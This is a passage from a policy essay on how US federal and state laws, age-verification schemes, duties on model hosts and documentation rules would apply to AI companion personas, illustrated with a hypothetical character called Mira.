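The bill would do little about open weights. It applies to anyone who makes a chatbot "publicly available to end consumers", and defines a chatbot as an interactive service or a software application. Mira's card is neither, and a file of weights probably isn't either. The original text would also have punished people who "design" or "develop" a chatbot in reckless disregard of certain dangers, which could have covered whoever fine-tuned her model, but the committee removed those words. The bill is more likely to cover SillyTavern's volunteers, because SillyTavern is a software application. They might have to require accounts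 and proof of age from people using the program on their own computers, but anyone could delete that step from the published code. The bill doesn't cover someone who runs Mira only for themselves, because they make nothing available to the public.

The sponsors base their case on harm to children. In their findings, they list grooming, addiction and self-harm, and describe companions that exploit the "developmental vulnerabilities of minors". A ban also has a practical advantage over parental controls, because parents can set limits only on apps they know about. Technology companies are still seeking exemptions in state bills, as McQue reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026), which gives child-safety campaigners another reason to want a firm federal rule. The GUARD Act allows fewer exemptions, since it excludes only tools confined to a narrow purpose.

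The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls the concerns about harm to children real and acknowledges that the committee narrowed the bill, but it objects that age checks would still tie use of a companion to a person's real identity. Millions of Americans lack a current identity document or an account at a major bank, and others would stop using a lawful service rather than hand over such information.

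This privacy objection is especially strong for a persona like Mira, because a leak from her app could attach a name to a year of love letters, while a leak from a shopping site reveals what someone bought. The bill requires operators to collect as little age data as possible, protect it, delete it when they no longer need it and never sell it, but a firm of two people is poorly equipped to keep identity documents safe. The founders could reduce the danger by hiring a verification company that tells them only whether a user is an adult, though they would remain liable if the check failed.

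EFF also finds the definition unclear and worries that it could cover a customer service bot that responds kindly to a frustrated caller. The exclusion for narrow tools resolves much of this concern. The definition could more plausibly cover a general assistant that comforts an upset user, since it discusses any topic and engages with emotional disclosures.

Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* criticises the bill's original text, which had $100,000 penalties and required a notice every 30 minutes. Several of its objections still apply to the committee's version, which doesn't let parents give permission, treats a seventeen-year-old the same as a small child, and offers no safe harbour to a developer who tests carefully and fixes problems.

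R Street would also leave the choice to parents and cites a Pew survey in which more teenagers said chatbots had a positive effect on their lives than a negative one. But the survey covered chatbots in general, including those that help with homework, so it is weak evidence about AI girlfriends.

Several rival bills would regulate minors' use of chatbots rather than ban it. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April, would let parents set time limits, change privacy settings and switch off rewards and push notifications (Ambrose, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, 2026). Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff say the SAFE KIDS Act, which they proposed in June, would make providers put child safety, privacy and parents first (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*,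 2026). A July bill would ban chatbots from engaging in romantic interactions with children or encouraging self-harm (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). That bill is the closest to the rules in Washington and Oregon, and it would let a fifteen-year-old talk to Mira as long as Mira did not interact with him romantically.

### Federal law in December 2026

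The GUARD Act has been on the Senate's calendar since May 11 and appears to have had no vote in the full Senate. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors must start again.

Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is equally unsettled. As of early December, no federal law displaces the state companion laws, though politicians have made several attempts at a broader deal on AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state law that made fine-tuners test their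 models might target development, but a duty to show a notice inside an app probably doesn't. The draft could therefore let states regulate Mira's hosted app but not whoever trained her weights.

The White House offered to support federal online safety laws and age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Free speech groups objected. By September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) notes that they had published no text, so nobody could tell whether the bill would override the companion laws. Two days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before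 the midterm elections had essentially gone.

The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law will still have to survive a veto by a president whose administration favours light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Child safety may be the easiest subject for winning those votes, since seven of the GUARD Act's sponsors are Republicans. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

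If the GUARD Act passed, it would preserve any state law "at least as protective" of users, a clause that could cause disputes. Washington's law is weaker than the Act in letting minors talk to Mira under restrictions, but stronger in requiring reminders for adults every three hours. A company could argue that the Washington law as a whole does not qualify. The Reason Foundation dislikes the clause because it wants one federal standard, so that developers don't face different duties in each state.

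### Age signals from devices and app stores

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses a less intrusive way to identify children. Whoever sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age or birth date, and the operating system then sends apps the user's age bracket. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* links this approach to worries about age checks by individual sites, and cites a data breach at Discord as an example.

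The burden on Mira's founders would be small. They would have to program the app to request the signal, but they would never handle an identity document. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a developer may not ask for more information than it needs to comply, or share the signal with others unless the act requires it. A developer who receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range. That knowledge triggers SB 243's duties towards minors, so the developer can't avoid them by claiming not to know the user's age.

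The signal is only as accurate as the date someone typed in, so a teenager who sets up his own phone can claim to be 30. Operating system providers that make a good-faith effort aren't liable for wrong signals, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. Providers have until July 1, 2027, to let people enter an age on devices they already own.

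Open-source software exposed a larger limit. Linux developers and EFF objected that nobody could sensibly carry out these duties for a free operating system, and the legislator who wrote AB 1043 responded with an amending bill, AB 1856. CyberInsider reports that it passed the Senate 39 to 0 on August 26 and the Assembly 69 to 0 the next day. It would become law unless Governor Newsom vetoed it by the end of September. Under the amendment, people who distribute a system under a licence to copy, redistribute and modify it are not operating system providers, according to Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact*.

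ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026) observes that age signalling "assumes an identifiable operator who can be held accountable". The companion laws rest on the same assumption. Legislators also dropped a plan to extend the duties to browsers and websites, so the founders would get no signal from someone who opens Mira as a web page. A teenager running a local model through SillyTavern on Linux would send no signal, and there would be no operator to receive one.

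Critics disagree about whether the state should build such a system. EFF welcomed the open-source exemption in May but argued that sorting users by age still endangers their speech, privacy and security. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, prefers a "child flag" that parents can switch on for a device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child. Adults would not have to disclose anything, but the flag would not protect children whose parents never found the setting.

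Either system would suit a small developer much better than the GUARD Act's checks. But the Act would probably not accept California's signal on its own, because it counts age information from a device only if the account holder has verified that information with identification. If Congress passed the bill as it stands, the founders might have to build both.

### Duties on hosts and distributors

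Someone still has to store Mira's weights, and a company often runs the model. Tse and colleagues call distribution platforms and downstream deployers "the main remaining levers" once a model is public. These companies have addresses and revenue, which most persona makers lack.

A repository can't realistically check every model in advance. Gomes puts the number of public models on Hugging Face at more than two million by 2025. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one person 333,000 hours, or about 185 years of full-time work. Responding to complaints would take much less work. A repository could be required to investigate a credible complaint within a fixed time and remove a model trained, for instance, to encourage suicide. It could also keep warnings attached when someone uploads a modified copy. Tse and colleagues note that a model's use restrictions often disappear at that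 point.

Companies that host models can do more, because the conversation passes through their machines. If one host offered a crisis detector, it could protect the users of hundreds of small apps and front ends whose makers could not build one. This would be the most useful single measure for users of tiny services, though it would not protect anyone who runs Mira at home.

Having the host run the crisis detector would also mean that a company the user has never heard of scans her most intimate messages. The law could limit the harm by requiring the host to discard each message after checking it and to send any alert only to the app, which would then show the crisis line. A host that kept or reported conversations would create the kind of privacy risk that EFF fears from age checks.

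Gomes raises a different objection to strict rules for the visible part of the system. If access becomes too difficult, people move to informal channels and foreign providers that nobody can audit. This is a strong argument against an outright ban on persona models, but a weaker one against a complaints procedure, because almost no users would move in response to one.

Some writers propose that platforms check their customers' identities, as banks do. This may be reasonable when a company rents powerful computers, but requiring it of someone who posts a page of text about an imaginary woman would place too heavy a burden on anonymous writing.

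### Documentation and safeguards before release

Founders who want to build a responsible Mira often can't tell how safe the underlying model is. Chae and colleagues found that 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card, a document describing the model, and 75.2% had some safety-specific content. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful text. A developer choosing a model for a companion app needs to know how the model was tested and when its safeguards tend to fail, for example during role play or over a long conversation, but the safety sections rarely explained either.

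Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly developers documented safety and governance. Chae and colleagues therefore propose a standard "safety card", which would record which models a model was built from, where its safety training came from and how it behaved in repeatable tests.

A short model card could help even with hobbyist models. Mira's fine-tuner might have to state which model she started from, whether she removed any safeguards, and whether she tested Mira with messages from a suicidal user. That would take an hour or two, and it would help an injured user's lawyer trace the weights. But a fine-tuner could lie. Researchers can infer a model's ancestry from its weights, though Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a determined person can defeat these methods. The user who falls in love with Mira will never read the card either, so better documentation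 mostly helps careful builders.

Developers can also release a model in stages and publish its weights last, which gives them time to find problems while they can still correct them. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But the delay affects smaller competitors and researchers most.

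Another method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues describe this as one of the most durable defences available and say it doesn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks. It works best for specialised knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, which Mira's most troubling lines don't require. "Please don't leave me" appears in many novels and songs, and a model trained on text without that sentiment would be a poor writer.

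Both measures also come too late for the models people already have. Tse and colleagues address frontier models, those near the limit of current capabilities, and recommend lighter measures for releases well below that limit, which include most models that people run at home. The Senate negotiators' power to block releases would likewise concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems. Either policy might therefore fully achieve its aims without ever affecting Mira.

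Alibaba's Qwen team has published a separate model that checks prompts and replies for safety problems. If developers routinely released such a checker with their weights, along with tests on emotional conversations, small operators like Mira's founders could use it instead of writing their own, although those who did not care could leave it off.

### Lighter duties for small operators

Compliance costs don't shrink with a company's revenue. Suppose a lawyer, a psychologist and a detection program cost $5,000 a year. That would have been trivial for Character.AI even in the months before its bankruptcy, but it would be more than four times Seewa AI's annual revenue. A founder in that position may block whole states, ignore the law, or close the app and post the character card for anyone to use, which would leave the persona without an operator.

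Legislators could reduce the paperwork for small companies while keeping the protections for users. A company with a few hundred users would still have to show the AI notice, offer crisis referrals and prevent Mira from engaging in romantic conversations with users it knows are children. It could skip the annual report on referrals and get 30 days to correct a first mistake that harmed nobody. The state could supply a tested crisis detector, a standard notice and a set of sample conversations for testing. The Reason Foundation's request for a safe harbour fits this approach, provided the operator has to show what it tested and what it fixed.

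Parents have a serious objection to lighter rules for small developers. A child in distress is no safer with an app that has 300 users than with one that has 30 million, and the small app is less likely to employ anyone who would notice. A size threshold also gives companies a reason to split into several small ones. These are good reasons to apply the core duties to everyone and to count related companies together, but weaker reasons to make a two-founder company write a report that no one can use.

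Lighter duties would cost the state some money and might let a few careless operators avoid scrutiny. They would not affect anonymous developers, who can ignore light duties as easily as heavy ones. To reach them, regulators would have to go through a host, an app store or a payment firm.

### Whether to regulate private local use

A lonely man who runs Mira at home can become just as dependent on her as a subscriber can, but if he tells her he wants to die, no one will show him a crisis line. If regulation is meant to protect users, it seems odd to exclude the person with the least protection.

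But any rule that worked inside the home would need someone to watch what he types. Gomes proposes building checks into hardware to verify what a chip is running and limit unverified workloads. The proposal targets threats such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and even there Gomes recognises problems with older hardware and civil liberties. Gaming cards already in people's homes can run Mira without any such check. Replacing or controlling them to stop a fictional character from declaring her love would be far out of proportion.

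American law also gives private reading unusual protection. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for possessing obscene films at home. The Court later allowed states to ban private possession of child sexual abuse material, because producing it harms real children. A text persona that an adult runs only for himself is much closer to the films in *Stanley*. Criminal law still applies if he uses it to produce illegal images or threaten someone.

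No one knows how large the problem is, either. OpenRouter's statistics leave out local use, and the interviews with people attached to AI companions mostly concern commercial services. Legislators would need evidence that local users come to serious harm, and that a rule would do more to help them than to push them towards tools that are harder to find, before they considered intruding this far.

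Voluntary measures could reach some of these people without surveillance. SillyTavern's developers could include a small detector that runs on the user's computer, shows a local crisis number and reports to nobody. Users could switch it off, but many people never change default settings. The case for intervention is stronger for teenagers than for adults, and a parent who owns the computer has more practical control over a teenager's use than any regulator. For adults, legal duties would be better placed on the last business that handles Mira before she reaches the home, usually the host or repository that supplied the model.
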